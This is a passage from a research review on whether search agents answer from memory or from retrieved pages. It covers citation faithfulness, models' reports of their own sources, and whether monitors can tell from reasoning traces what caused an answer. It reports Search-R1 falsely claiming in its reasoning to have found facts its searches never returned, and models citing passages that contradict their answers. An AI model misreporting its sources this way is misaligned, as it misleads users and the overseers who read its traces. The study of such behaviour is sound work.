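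But this result is close to the opposite of agents overriding the evidence with memory. Their scores fell by about three-quarters after they read pages that didn't support the right answer. If they had answered from memory regardless of what they read, their scores would have stayed near 26%. Memory may have guided their queries, but it seldom determined the final answer.

It is unclear how many of the lost answers were firm memories to begin with. If a model has the same chance p of being right on each attempt, its chance of being right at least once in four is

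1 − (1 − p)⁴

If p is 7.3% for every question, the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries is 26%. The average accuracy on a single attempt could therefore be between about 7% and 26%. If it is near 7%, many of the "memorised" answers would be educated guesses that happened to be right once in four tries.

The two conditions also had different instructions. Without tools, the prompt told the models to commit to an answer and "make your best educated guess" when uncertain. With search, the prompt for most of the models told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that followed both instructions would answer fewer questions with search even if irrelevant pages had no effect on its memory. This phrase can't be the whole explanation, because the two Kimi models had a different search prompt and lost an even larger share of their scores. The published scores don't separate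 wrong answers from questions the agent declined to answer, so it's unclear from them how much of the drop is due to caution.

Other experiments suggest that irrelevant pages make models both more cautious and more likely to change their answers. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. Gemma declined to answer 58% of the time, Qwen3.5 42%, gpt-oss 32% and Nemotron less than 1%. Without any passages, the same models declined 8.5%, 2%, 29% and 1.5% of the time. (The comparison is rough, because the models always saw their own earlier answer in the runs without passages and only sometimes in the others.)

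The irrelevant passages also made models less likely to repeat an earlier answer they had offered as a tentative guess. They repeated it in 84% of their definite answers without passages, but in only 59% with them. This is fairly direct evidence that irrelevant text can displace what a model would otherwise say. But all the earlier answers were wrong by design, so the experiment doesn't show that correct memories are displaced as easily.

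Some evidence counts against caution as the main cause. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, asked nine models questions that had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Eight of them declined to answer less often when they had a search tool, although the difference was under six percentage points for seven of those eight. Search results may make a model more inclined to answer. But the models in the blocking experiment may have behaved differently, because their questions did have answers, which the researchers had hidden.

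Whether the fall counts as a failure depends on what an agent should do when its search finds nothing. The researchers who ran the blocking experiment think a robust agent would keep a plausible answer from memory. The scoring rule in *DeepStress* reflects a different view. It gives full marks for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and 1 − ρ for declining, where ρ measures how reliable the retrieved documents were. If all the documents are irrelevant, ρ is zero, so an agent that knew the answer but declined because it found no support would still get full marks.

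On the 366 questions compared in the six-agent study, agents almost never answered correctly without finding the key document. This doesn't show that memory contributes little, because an agent that already knows an answer can search for it by name and is then likely to find the document. The runs that missed the document are therefore mostly runs in which the agent didn't know the answer. The blocking experiment avoids this problem by removing the documents from every run.

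Together, the query-origin and blocking results support the claim that agents take many of their queries from their own ideas but, on these hard questions, rarely reach the right answer unless a supporting document is there to find. They do not establish that agents merely verify what they already know. Someone who suspects an answer, looks it up and gives it only if a source confirms it would produce the same pattern. Such a search is a real check only if it also rejects wrong guesses, and neither experiment measured how often it does. The results from Pagadala and colleagues suggest that most models drop a wrong guess after reading the right passage, but that agents often fail to reach it.

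### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

Ordinary search tools return their closest matches even when none is relevant. A search for a missing document therefore looks much like a successful one, which may be part of the reason irrelevant pages are so disruptive. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tests what happens when the tool reports that a search has failed.

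Their index held 21 million passages from Wikipedia. They chose 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, two standard question sets, and deleted the articles that contained the answers. A filter removed any other passage in which an answer appeared. They scanned all roughly 267,000 passages that agents had seen and found none that contained the answer, so a correct answer could only have come from memory.

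They compared three conditions. In the first, the tool returned its usual closest matches, all of them irrelevant. In the second, the results were the same, but the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results didn't support an answer. In the third, the tool returned no passages, only a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table gives averages over the two question sets, rounded to whole percentages.

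| Agent | Declined: irrelevant results | Declined: prompt instruction | Declined: tool message | Right from memory: irrelevant results | Right from memory: prompt instruction | Right from memory: tool message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
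| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 41% | 26% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 4% | not tested | 5% |

When given irrelevant results, the two Qwen3 models usually answered, and usually wrongly, but they almost always declined when the tool reported that it had found nothing. Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers given after irrelevant results copied words from an irrelevant passage. This is evidence, missing from the blocking experiment, that irrelevant pages lead agents to wrong answers as well as making them cautious.

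By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined in only about 3% of cases after the message. They gave a correct answer from memory in 39% and a wrong one in about 43%. In most of the rest, Sonnet gave no usable final answer. The scoring matched answers by their wording, so it probably counted some correct answers as wrong. Even so, a user who received an answer from one of these models after a failed search couldn't have been confident that it was right.

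The models gave these answers without evidence. The answers aren't overrides, because no document contradicted them. The models didn't disobey the tool's message either, because it contained no instruction to withhold an answer.

The results for the two Claude models also show that irrelevant pages don't always stop a model from answering from memory. Opus 5.5 gave the right answer from memory 41% of the time with irrelevant passages in front of it and 45% of the time with the message instead, a far smaller difference than in the BrowseComp-Plus experiment. The questions probably explain much of the contrast. Those in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are about facts in Wikipedia that a large model may know well, and the agents usually searched only a few times. A BrowseComp-Plus question combines many obscure clues, and a long search gives an agent many more chances to follow a misleading page.

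Chandradevan and colleagues also found a sign that models' memory guides their searches. Their filter had to remove a passage containing the answer in 27–36% of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18–24% for the Qwen models. They attribute the difference to Claude's tendency to search for its own guess at the answer. A query that names the guess tends to bring up passages that mention it.

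Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, rarely declined to answer. Its training had rewarded exact matches with the correct answer and never rewarded "unknown". The message made it search more, but it still answered, and more than nine in ten of its answers were wrong. In 72% of these wrong runs, it claimed in its reasoning to have found something that its searches had not returned. Chandradevan and colleagues note that in one run it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius", after four searches that had each returned only the message. That is true in *Hamlet*, but the model can't have found it in the search results. Anyone who read the reasoning without checking the tool's output would think the search had succeeded.

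### The tool's message and the prompt instruction

The message was much more effective than the instruction for the agents that responded to it. On average, the two Qwen models and Haiku declined 24.4% of the time with irrelevant results, 32.3% with the instruction and 83.7% with the message. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern, declining 17.3% of the time with the instruction and 3.2% with the message.

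Besides where the words appear, the conditions differ in what the agent sees and what it is told to do. The instruction tells the agent what to do but leaves the irrelevant passages in its context, so the agent has to judge whether they support an answer. The message removes those passages but doesn't tell the agent what to do next. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried a longer message, which suggested trying a different query, or answering "unknown" if the search results couldn't answer the question. This raised the rate at which Haiku declined to answer from 57% to 81%, but Sonnet and Opus still declined only 5–6% of the time.

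One possible reason is that developers often train models to treat text from tools as information, not commands, because a web page might contain malicious instructions. The study didn't test this explanation, and Haiku's response to the longer message shows that it can't apply equally to every Claude model.

Telling a model not to guess can also reduce the number of correct answers it gives. Opus 5.5 declined about 20 percentage points more often with the instruction, which lowered its correct answers from memory by 16 points and its wrong answers by only 4. Sonnet 5.5 lost about 3 points of correct answers and 6 points of wrong ones. The instruction didn't reduce either model's accuracy when the articles were left in the index, so the models lost correct answers only on questions they couldn't support from their search. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on whether the user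 wants the most likely answer or only an answer that a source supports.

### Familiar content in an indexed collection

An agent might also skip the reading because the material looks familiar. Mainen (March 2026) reported such a case in *The Library Theorem*. GPT-4o-mini had to look up a key in a collection of pages and submit the value listed beside it. The agent could consult an index, but it had to call a tool to see any page. Each attempt ended if it used more than 100,000 tokens.

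Mainen varied what was on the pages. Some listed random four-letter strings beside random numbers, and some listed ordinary integers, with 247 as the value of item 247. Others contained one-sentence encyclopaedia facts about words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene". With a two-level index, in which a table of sections leads to a table of pages, the agent read one page and gave the correct value in every test with integers. With random strings, it was right in 90–100% of attempts in collections of up to 500 items. With encyclopaedia facts, it was right in 90% of attempts with 50 or 100 items, but only 27% with 200 items and 43% with 500.

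In at least half of the attempts with 200 encyclopaedia items, the agent never opened a content page. Mainen attributes this to the agent recognising the material and beginning to answer from memory instead of following the index. If so, familiarity can stop an agent from reading evidence that is easy to find.

The details make this explanation less certain. With a simple one-level index, the same agent read the encyclopaedia pages and was right in every attempt with 200 items and in 90% with 500, so familiar content alone wasn't enough to cause the failure. In 22 of the 30 attempts with 200 items and a two-level index, the agent ran out of tokens rather than confidently submitting a memorised answer. With 500 items, the typical attempt included reading a page, but most attempts still failed.

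The integer test also fits the explanation poorly, because the agent always looked up item 247 even though its value was obvious. The encyclopaedia test was the only one with words as keys, and a weak model may find it harder to locate a word in two levels of alphabetical ranges than a number in numerical ones. An encyclopaedia of invented words would have separated this difficulty from the effect of familiarity. Mainen repeated parts of the experiment with GPT-5.4, which succeeded every time, but those tests used only random strings, so whether a newer model would skip familiar pages remains untested.

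### Do stronger models rely on memory more?

A stronger model usually has more knowledge to fall back on. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions without retrieval. DeepSeek got 36.65% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%. If both models answered from memory whenever a search failed, DeepSeek would be right from memory about twice as often, even if it were no more inclined to ignore evidence.

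The clearest evidence that stronger models use memory more comes from the Claude models in the tool-refusal study. With irrelevant search results, Haiku 4.5 answered correctly from memory 12% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 32% and Opus 5.5 41%. Sonnet and Opus also declined far less often than Haiku after the tool's message, so greater accuracy when they answered doesn't fully explain the difference. They may still have declined less because they knew more, since a model that is confident of an answer has less reason to decline. The study doesn't compare the models on questions they could all answer without searching, which would separate the effect of knowledge from a greater tendency to rely on memory.

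On harder questions, the stronger agents did better mainly because they found more of the evidence. When the six-agent study compared agents on the same questions, differences in retrieval accounted for 56–60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the six. Memory may still have guided their queries, but the result fits the blocking experiment, in which even models with good closed-book scores did badly without the evidence.

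More knowledge doesn't reliably protect a model from irrelevant pages, either. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score in that experiment, and its score fell the most. GLM 5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 had similar closed-book scores, but with the evidence removed, GLM kept 40% of its score and Kimi kept 9%. Differences in training and prompts may matter more than general ability.

The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern to the Claude models. Qwen3-32B declined more often than the smaller Qwen3-8B in all three conditions of the tool-refusal study. Qwen3-32B gave no correct answers from memory after the tool's message, although it gave a few when the tool returned irrelevant passages.

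## Do citations and a model's own statements show where an answer came from?

Search products usually attach citations to their answers so that people can check them. A reader who sees a citation after a chief executive's name will probably assume that the agent took the name from that page. The agent may also say where it found the name, either in its reasoning or when the user asks. In the systems discussed here, the model produces its citations and its statements about sources by predicting text, as it does the answer, so neither is guaranteed to describe how the answer came about.

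### Correct citations and faithful citations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with retrieved passages in its context. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

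In one example, a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document in its context states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document would be incorrect. Citing the other document is correct, but it is faithful only if the model used that document to produce the answer. If the model answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to fit, the citation is a post-rationalisation.

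Most evaluations of cited answers measure only correctness. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives figures from one such evaluation, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Results can be much worse when several models pass material to one another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems that write long research reports. The component that assembles the final report made mistakes in 17%, 31% and 93% of the sampled sentences that needed a citation. Some of these sentences contained claims that the component's own input didn't support, and others had missing or insufficient citations. (Hirsch and colleagues call text faithful if its input supports it, which is closer to what Wallat and colleagues call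 correct.)

A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to confirm a claim, but faithfulness (whether the model actually based its answer on the cited page) matters once the page changes, as in the earlier example of the new chief executive.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalisation that requires no access to a model's internals. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a modified version in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in its answer and appended them to a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence. They then reran the model with the same prompt and checked which passage it cited for the same claim.

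In one test, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him, which mentions the role. Another of the five passages summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. They added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

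The original test used Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to give cited answers. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

These rates come with no comparison run. A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. They then subtract one rate from the other:

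attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

How much the control matters depends on where the words are planted. If they are planted in a passage the model hadn't cited before, removing them restores the original input exactly. The models in this study always chose the most likely next token, so they repeated their original answers and the control rate was zero.

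The results were very different when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage gave a raw rate of 79–90%. This doesn't by itself show post-rationalisation, because the model cited the passage every time without the planted words; Khan and Bhuyan had chosen it because it had been cited. Subtracting this 100% baseline gave a negative attributable rate, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from, the planted words raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 points.

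Their main measure uses relevant passages that the model hadn't cited. The table gives the attributable rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
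| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model's citation followed the planted words for about one claim in seven on Natural Questions and about one in 34 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses general web text and has longer answers, while the other three sets are based on Wikipedia, but the study can't show which difference matters. A rate measured on one set of questions doesn't necessarily apply to others.

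The control doesn't explain why 14% is so much lower than the original study's 57%, because the control rate for this kind of passage is zero whenever the output is deterministic. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the model repeated its earlier statement, which happened 63–70% of the time. If the remaining cases were counted as ones in which the citation didn't move, the 57% would fall to roughly 36–40%. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the models, the prompts or the length of the planted phrases.

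A planting test on a commercial agent would also have to account for random variation. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved complete search sessions from a GPT-5.4 agent and had the model write the final answer again. In a sample of these sessions, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed even though the input was identical. Researchers would need to run the test repeatedly with and without the planted words to avoid mistaking some of this variation for an effect of the words.

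### Does training for correct answers improve citations?

The three agents in the table learned to search through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. R-Search also received some credit for steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on citations. If learning to find answers also taught a model to cite the pages it used, the agents should have lower rates than the base model.

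There is no sign of that. Search-R1 and ReSearch did slightly better than the base model on some question sets and slightly worse on others, but none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four sets, though only the three-point increase on RAGTruth was significant.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. But seven points is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on that set runs from 6.9 points below the base model to 4.2 points above it, so a substantial improvement there is still possible. The results do rule out that training for correct answers nearly eliminates the problem.

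Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Its citation results might be different if it had done its own searching.

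### What a moved citation proves

A citation that moves to the planted words shows that the wording of a passage can determine which passage the model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. In the Joker example, the article about Ledger was in the context during both runs, so the model could have taken his name from it each time.

Suppose one model copies the name from that article and then chooses a citation by looking for matching words. Another model remembers the name from training and chooses a citation by judging which passage best supports the claim. The planting test would flag the model that read the article and pass the model that answered from memory. A low rate on this test is therefore not evidence that a model's answers depend on what it reads. (Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising models in training when their citations follow planted words, but a model could avoid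 that penalty by citing more carefully while still answering from memory.)

The test also gives more evidence about the altered run than about the original one. The cartoon summary can't have been the source of the original answer, so citing it afterwards is clearly a mistake. But the original answer's citation to the Ledger article may have been faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan mention a more charitable explanation, that the model was following instructions. The prompt required the model to answer only from the passages and to cite exactly one per sentence, and after the planting, the other passage did contain some of the claim's words. They haven't checked by hand how many flagged cases fit this explanation. The explanation seems weak for the Joker example, where the planted fragment ends before naming a role, but it could be stronger where the four words contain most of the claim.

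There is some direct evidence that models choose citations by matching names. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, changing the activity at the word "Uganda" could restore or prevent the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

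From this, van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites a source may run alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, a citation could be right or wrong regardless of where the answer came from. But they studied one fairly small model on single-fact questions, and they traced only what caused the citations, so the answers might still have come from the supporting documents.

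A page's presentation also affects how often a model cites it. Selvam and Ghosh found pairs of pages that supported the same fact and made two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version received on average half a citation more per answer, while the total number of citations did not increase. The wording also differed somewhat, so layout may not be the only cause. Since both versions contained the same facts, the number of citations a page receives is a poor guide to how much the answer depended on it.

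### Citations on answers that contradict the page

To find out whether models also cite pages when they answer from memory, researchers need to change the evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) adapted Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping test to answers with citations. They took a date or other number from the model's answer and replaced it with a false value throughout the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original value, they classed the claim as coming from memory.

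In one case, researchers altered the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give the date 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the altered passages. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, 1.2–15.7% of the claims that the researchers could classify came from memory in this way. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims that followed the passages, so a citation did not show that the model had taken the value from the text.

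These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the real one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. An early version of the test left the real dates in passage titles, where the model could read them, and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the memory-based claims with programs that judge whether a passage supports a sentence. Four such programs averaged 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The edits had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims, but the programs missed contradictions that a person would have noticed, such as 1037 versus 1866. The paper's explanation for the low score therefore can't apply to this experiment, because it assumes that a model answering from memory chooses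 a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check.

The explanation does apply when the page and the model's memory agree, which Yu and colleagues call a blind spot. The citation would then pass even a perfect check of whether the page supports the answer.

Replacing a value also creates a knowledge conflict, so a model could use a passage in the original run and still reject the altered version, as Abbas and colleagues accept. A model that knows an answer may also still rely on the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

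Sometimes a model points out, without being asked, that a source conflicts with what it remembers. When altered passages dated the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that date but added that it could be an error in the information provided. In about a quarter of its test cases, this model gave the false value, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Such a note gives the reader much more information than a citation does, but a model can write one only when its memory and the source disagree.

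### Naming a source in an explanation

A model can also name its source when it explains an answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdicts depend on the legal authority it names. They told seven open-weight models to name the authority governing each decision, and the models named the right one in 66.7–100% of responses. They then changed the authority but kept the facts of the case the same. In human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed between 30.0% and 76.7% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

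An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts may violate two different articles of a treaty, or neither. In another test, models chose the correct holding of a US court decision from several options after the researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text in place. The models changed their choice in at most 21.7% of cases, which may be sensible if the text contained the legal reasoning. The results do show that a model told to name an authority can easily name the right one, so the name alone is weak evidence of what determined the verdict.

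### Asking the model which source it used

There is reason to doubt an agent's reply when a user asks whether an answer came from a page or from its memory. After searches that returned no passages, Search-R1's reasoning included statements that it had found facts, which it can only have remembered or made up. A model might still retain some record of how it produced an answer and be able to report it when asked directly.

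Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated what a model relies on when it reports the source of its answer. They gave a model a one-sentence document and a question, and after it answered, asked whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. They told the model to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew. These were the four kinds of document and the expected results for a question about the capital of France:

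| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

A model could produce these reports in several ways. It might look back at the document for the answer, compare the answer with what it learned in training, or rely on information stored while it was answering.

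The researchers distinguished these possibilities by editing the model's key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores sets of numbers called keys and values for each token in this cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again when it writes later words. The same question and answer can have different stored numbers in two conversations if the model read different documents beforehand.

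The researchers removed the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with another document's, after the model had answered but before it saw the question about its source. None of the four models they tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, ever changed its reported source. A model that had read the sentence about Tokyo and answered "Tokyo" still reported the document as its source after an unrelated sentence replaced the document. The models could quote the new sentence when asked, so they could read it, but they didn't use it to decide which source to report.

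The researchers then left the document unchanged and replaced the stored state of the question and answer with that from another conversation. In one pair, both conversations had the answer "Paris", but one contained a supporting document and the other an irrelevant sentence. After the transplant, the model's report of where its answer came from always matched the conversation that had supplied the stored state. A model with only the irrelevant sentence in its context reported that its answer had come from the document. Transplants between conversations with the same kind of document did not change the report. When the researchers used Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, the report followed the transplanted state in 97–100% of cases, and editing the document left the report unchanged in at least 98%.

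These results are good evidence that the model's report of its source depends on something it stored while answering. The question and answer were word for word the same before and after the transplant, so in this setting the model isn't simply inventing an explanation from the visible text. For two of the models, the researchers also found a pattern in the stored values that they could strengthen or weaken to reverse the report. Applying the same change while the models were answering turned 71% of one model's document-based answers and 51% of the other's into memory-based ones, despite an instruction to follow the document. The stored information therefore seems to be connected to the choice of source.

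None of this measures how accurate the reports are. The researchers kept only conversations where the answer and the report matched the table, because they needed a known starting point for each edit. Most conversations qualified, but they used short factual questions and a single wording of the question about sources, and the Qwen models wrote no reasoning. None of the models had run a search.

The cache edits also differ from what happens when an agent's software deletes old search results to save space. After such a deletion, the software would normally have to reprocess the remaining text, which would rebuild the stored state of the question and answer as if the page had never been there. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent can report its sources correctly once the pages are gone from its context.

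A model's reports of where its words came from may also become less reliable after a long delay. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models could tell words they had produced from words the user had supplied. When asked immediately, all six models recognised every one of their own words. When asked only after a whole series of word pairs, without feedback, they identified 76% of the user's words correctly but only 38% of their own. Guessing would have given 50%, so they often attributed their own words to the user. If search agents have the same weakness, one that wrote down a guess early in a long run might later report it as something it had found.

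### Available or used?

The stored information may record that the model used the document, or only that the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two.

In one of their supplementary tests, they gave models a false document with a warning that it might be wrong and an instruction to prefer their own knowledge. For 48% of the facts with one model and 78% with another, the model followed the false document under the usual instructions, answered from memory under the warning, and reported the expected source both times. This rules out the possibility that the source a model reports depends only on whether a relevant document is present.

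But a model could produce all of these reports just by detecting whether its answer matches the document. It would report the document when the two agree, whether both say "Paris" or both say "Tokyo", and its own knowledge otherwise. This rule gives the wrong report only when the document contains the answer but the model would have written the same thing from memory without using it. Users most need the report in that case, because checking the citation can't show where the answer came from either. In the experiment, the researchers treated "document" as the expected report whenever the document stated the true answer. They had no independent way to tell whether the model took "Paris" from the document or already knew it, so nobody can say whether those reports were true.

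## What can a reader of the search log and reasoning trace conclude?

Even if a model can't reliably report where its answer came from, a person or program monitoring a search agent can still read the trace. Suppose the agent searches for a company's chief executive, opens a page that names A, and answers A. The monitor would naturally conclude that the agent took the name from the page.

### The decorative-trace argument

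A short argument suggests that this conclusion doesn't follow:

1. A monitor who sees only the trace has to infer from it what determined the answer.
2. The model's memory may have fixed the answer in advance, so that the agent would have given it whatever the search returned.
3. An agent that answers from memory can produce the same trace as an agent whose answer depends on the pages.
4. So the trace doesn't establish what determined the answer.

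If memory determined the answer, the trace is decorative, meaning that changing its search and reasoning steps would not change the answer. A particular trace may not be decorative, but a monitor can't rule out that it is.

The second premise is plausible for many familiar questions. In the tool-refusal study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered more than 40% of the questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The third premise holds when memory and the pages agree but fails in several other situations.

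If the trace shows an agent changing its mind after reading a page, the agent probably did not answer from memory alone. For example, it might write that the chief executive is probably A, open a page that names B, and answer B. The same is true if the answer concerns an event that happened after the model's training data ended, because the model could at best have guessed it. If no result in the log contains the name that the agent gives, the agent must have remembered it, inferred it or made it up. A reader can also use the log to identify Search-R1's false claims to have found facts.

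Even when a trace proves nothing, it may still be evidence. By Bayes' rule, a monitor should update the odds that the pages, and not memory, determined the answer as follows:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace | pages) / P(trace | memory)

If agents answering from retrieved evidence would produce this trace as often as agents answering from memory, the ratio of the first probability to the second is 1, and the trace doesn't help a monitor tell which source the agent used. This is roughly the case when an agent looks up the capital of France. With an obscure question, an agent may follow several leads without offering a guess and then name a person who appears on the last page it opened. An agent working from memory would seldom produce that trace, so the ratio is well above 1. The argument that a trace can't reveal the source is therefore strongest for well-known facts.

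A reader also can't tell from the trace whether an agent ignored its search results or used them to check a guess it would have dropped if the page had named someone else. In the second case, the search served a purpose even though it didn't change the answer.

### Cause, record and justification

A trace can play three roles. It is a cause of the answer if changing the trace would have changed the answer. It is a record if it accurately describes what happened during the run. It is a justification if it gives the reader good reason to believe the answer.

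The agent's software logs the queries and results, so that part of the record is reliable unless the software is faulty. The model writes the reasoning the same way it writes the answer. A reader can therefore conclude from the log that the agent opened an article at a certain point, but can't tell from a sentence in the reasoning alone, such as "the article settles it", whether the article determined the answer.

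The decorative-trace argument shows that a reader can't infer from the reasoning trace what caused the answer, since a model could write the same reasoning whether it relied on memory or on the pages it retrieved. But the log still records what the agent searched for and received, and a page that supports the answer still justifies it, even if the agent answered from memory.

It takes an experiment to find out whether a reasoning trace caused an agent's answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted or paraphrased models' written reasoning and found that the models could still reach correct answers. That supports the idea that some written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. But those experiments altered reasoning, not search results, and an agent could ignore its written reasoning while still relying heavily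 on the pages it retrieved.

### Why a supporting page may be enough

A defender of traces can accept all this and still reply that most readers don't need to know what caused the answer. A reader who wants to know who runs the company can open the cited page, see that it names A, and check that the page is recent and comes from a reliable publisher. If a doctor recognises a disease at a glance and then confirms it with a blood test, the patient can rely on the test without knowing how the doctor thought of the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a reader can rely on good evidence even if the agent found it after a lucky guess.

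The defender can add that the trace often shows when an agent is using its memory. If the agent writes "this sounds like A" before its first query, a reader can tell that it already had an answer in mind when it began searching. *LiveBrowseComp* relied on this visibility for its findings about where queries came from.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that decorative traces are useless or deceptive. For a single factual question, checking the page gives the reader most of what they wanted. The reply is weaker when the answer is a judgement based on dozens of documents, since a reader can't quickly check whether the agent left out documents that contradicted it.

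An early guess in the reasoning trace shows that memory influenced the search, but not whether the agent would have dropped the guess after reading a page that contradicted it. If the trace contains no early guess, the agent may still have had one, because it doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer.

### What a supporting page leaves open

A reader can't conclude from a supporting page that the agent would change its answer if the evidence changed. Suppose an agent checks the chief executives of a thousand companies every month, and every answer so far has been correct and well cited. If its memory agreed with the pages each time, the reader can infer very little from those answers about whether the agent will get it right when a company replaces its chief executive. The two-turn experiment on PopQA gives some reason for concern, because most of the models followed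 a contradicting sentence less often once they had given their own answer.

The reader may also miss problems with the training data. Someone who believes that an answer came from today's page has no reason to ask how old the model's memory is. Corrupted data is harder to catch than outdated data. If a false claim appears on many websites, a model may learn it in training and then retrieve the same websites when it searches. The reader may then count the answer and the page as two agreeing sources, when both come from the same error.

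Success on familiar questions is a poor reason to trust an agent on unfamiliar ones. An agent that correctly names the heads of famous companies may be good at reading business news, or it may just know the names. This matters when a user asks about a small private firm that hardly appeared in the training data. A supporting page is still useful if the agent finds one, but the user can learn little from the agent's earlier traces about how well it will search for that page or read it.

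These losses matter most to people who rely on an agent repeatedly, such as a developer deciding whether to deploy it. The losses might matter less if the agent flagged every page that contradicted its memory, because past flags would show users how it responds to such conflicts.

### How often models disclose a conflict

Luo and colleagues measured how often models do this on a final set of 86 questions. They used the false documents described earlier, which contradicted facts that all five models had learned. The program that wrote the documents was given no indication of which answers were true, so nothing prompted it to hedge the false ones.

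In a multiple-choice test that also included questions from two older benchmarks, the models read a false document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether the justification explicitly stated that the document's main claim conflicted with the tested model's prior knowledge. It separately judged the reasoning that preceded the answer.

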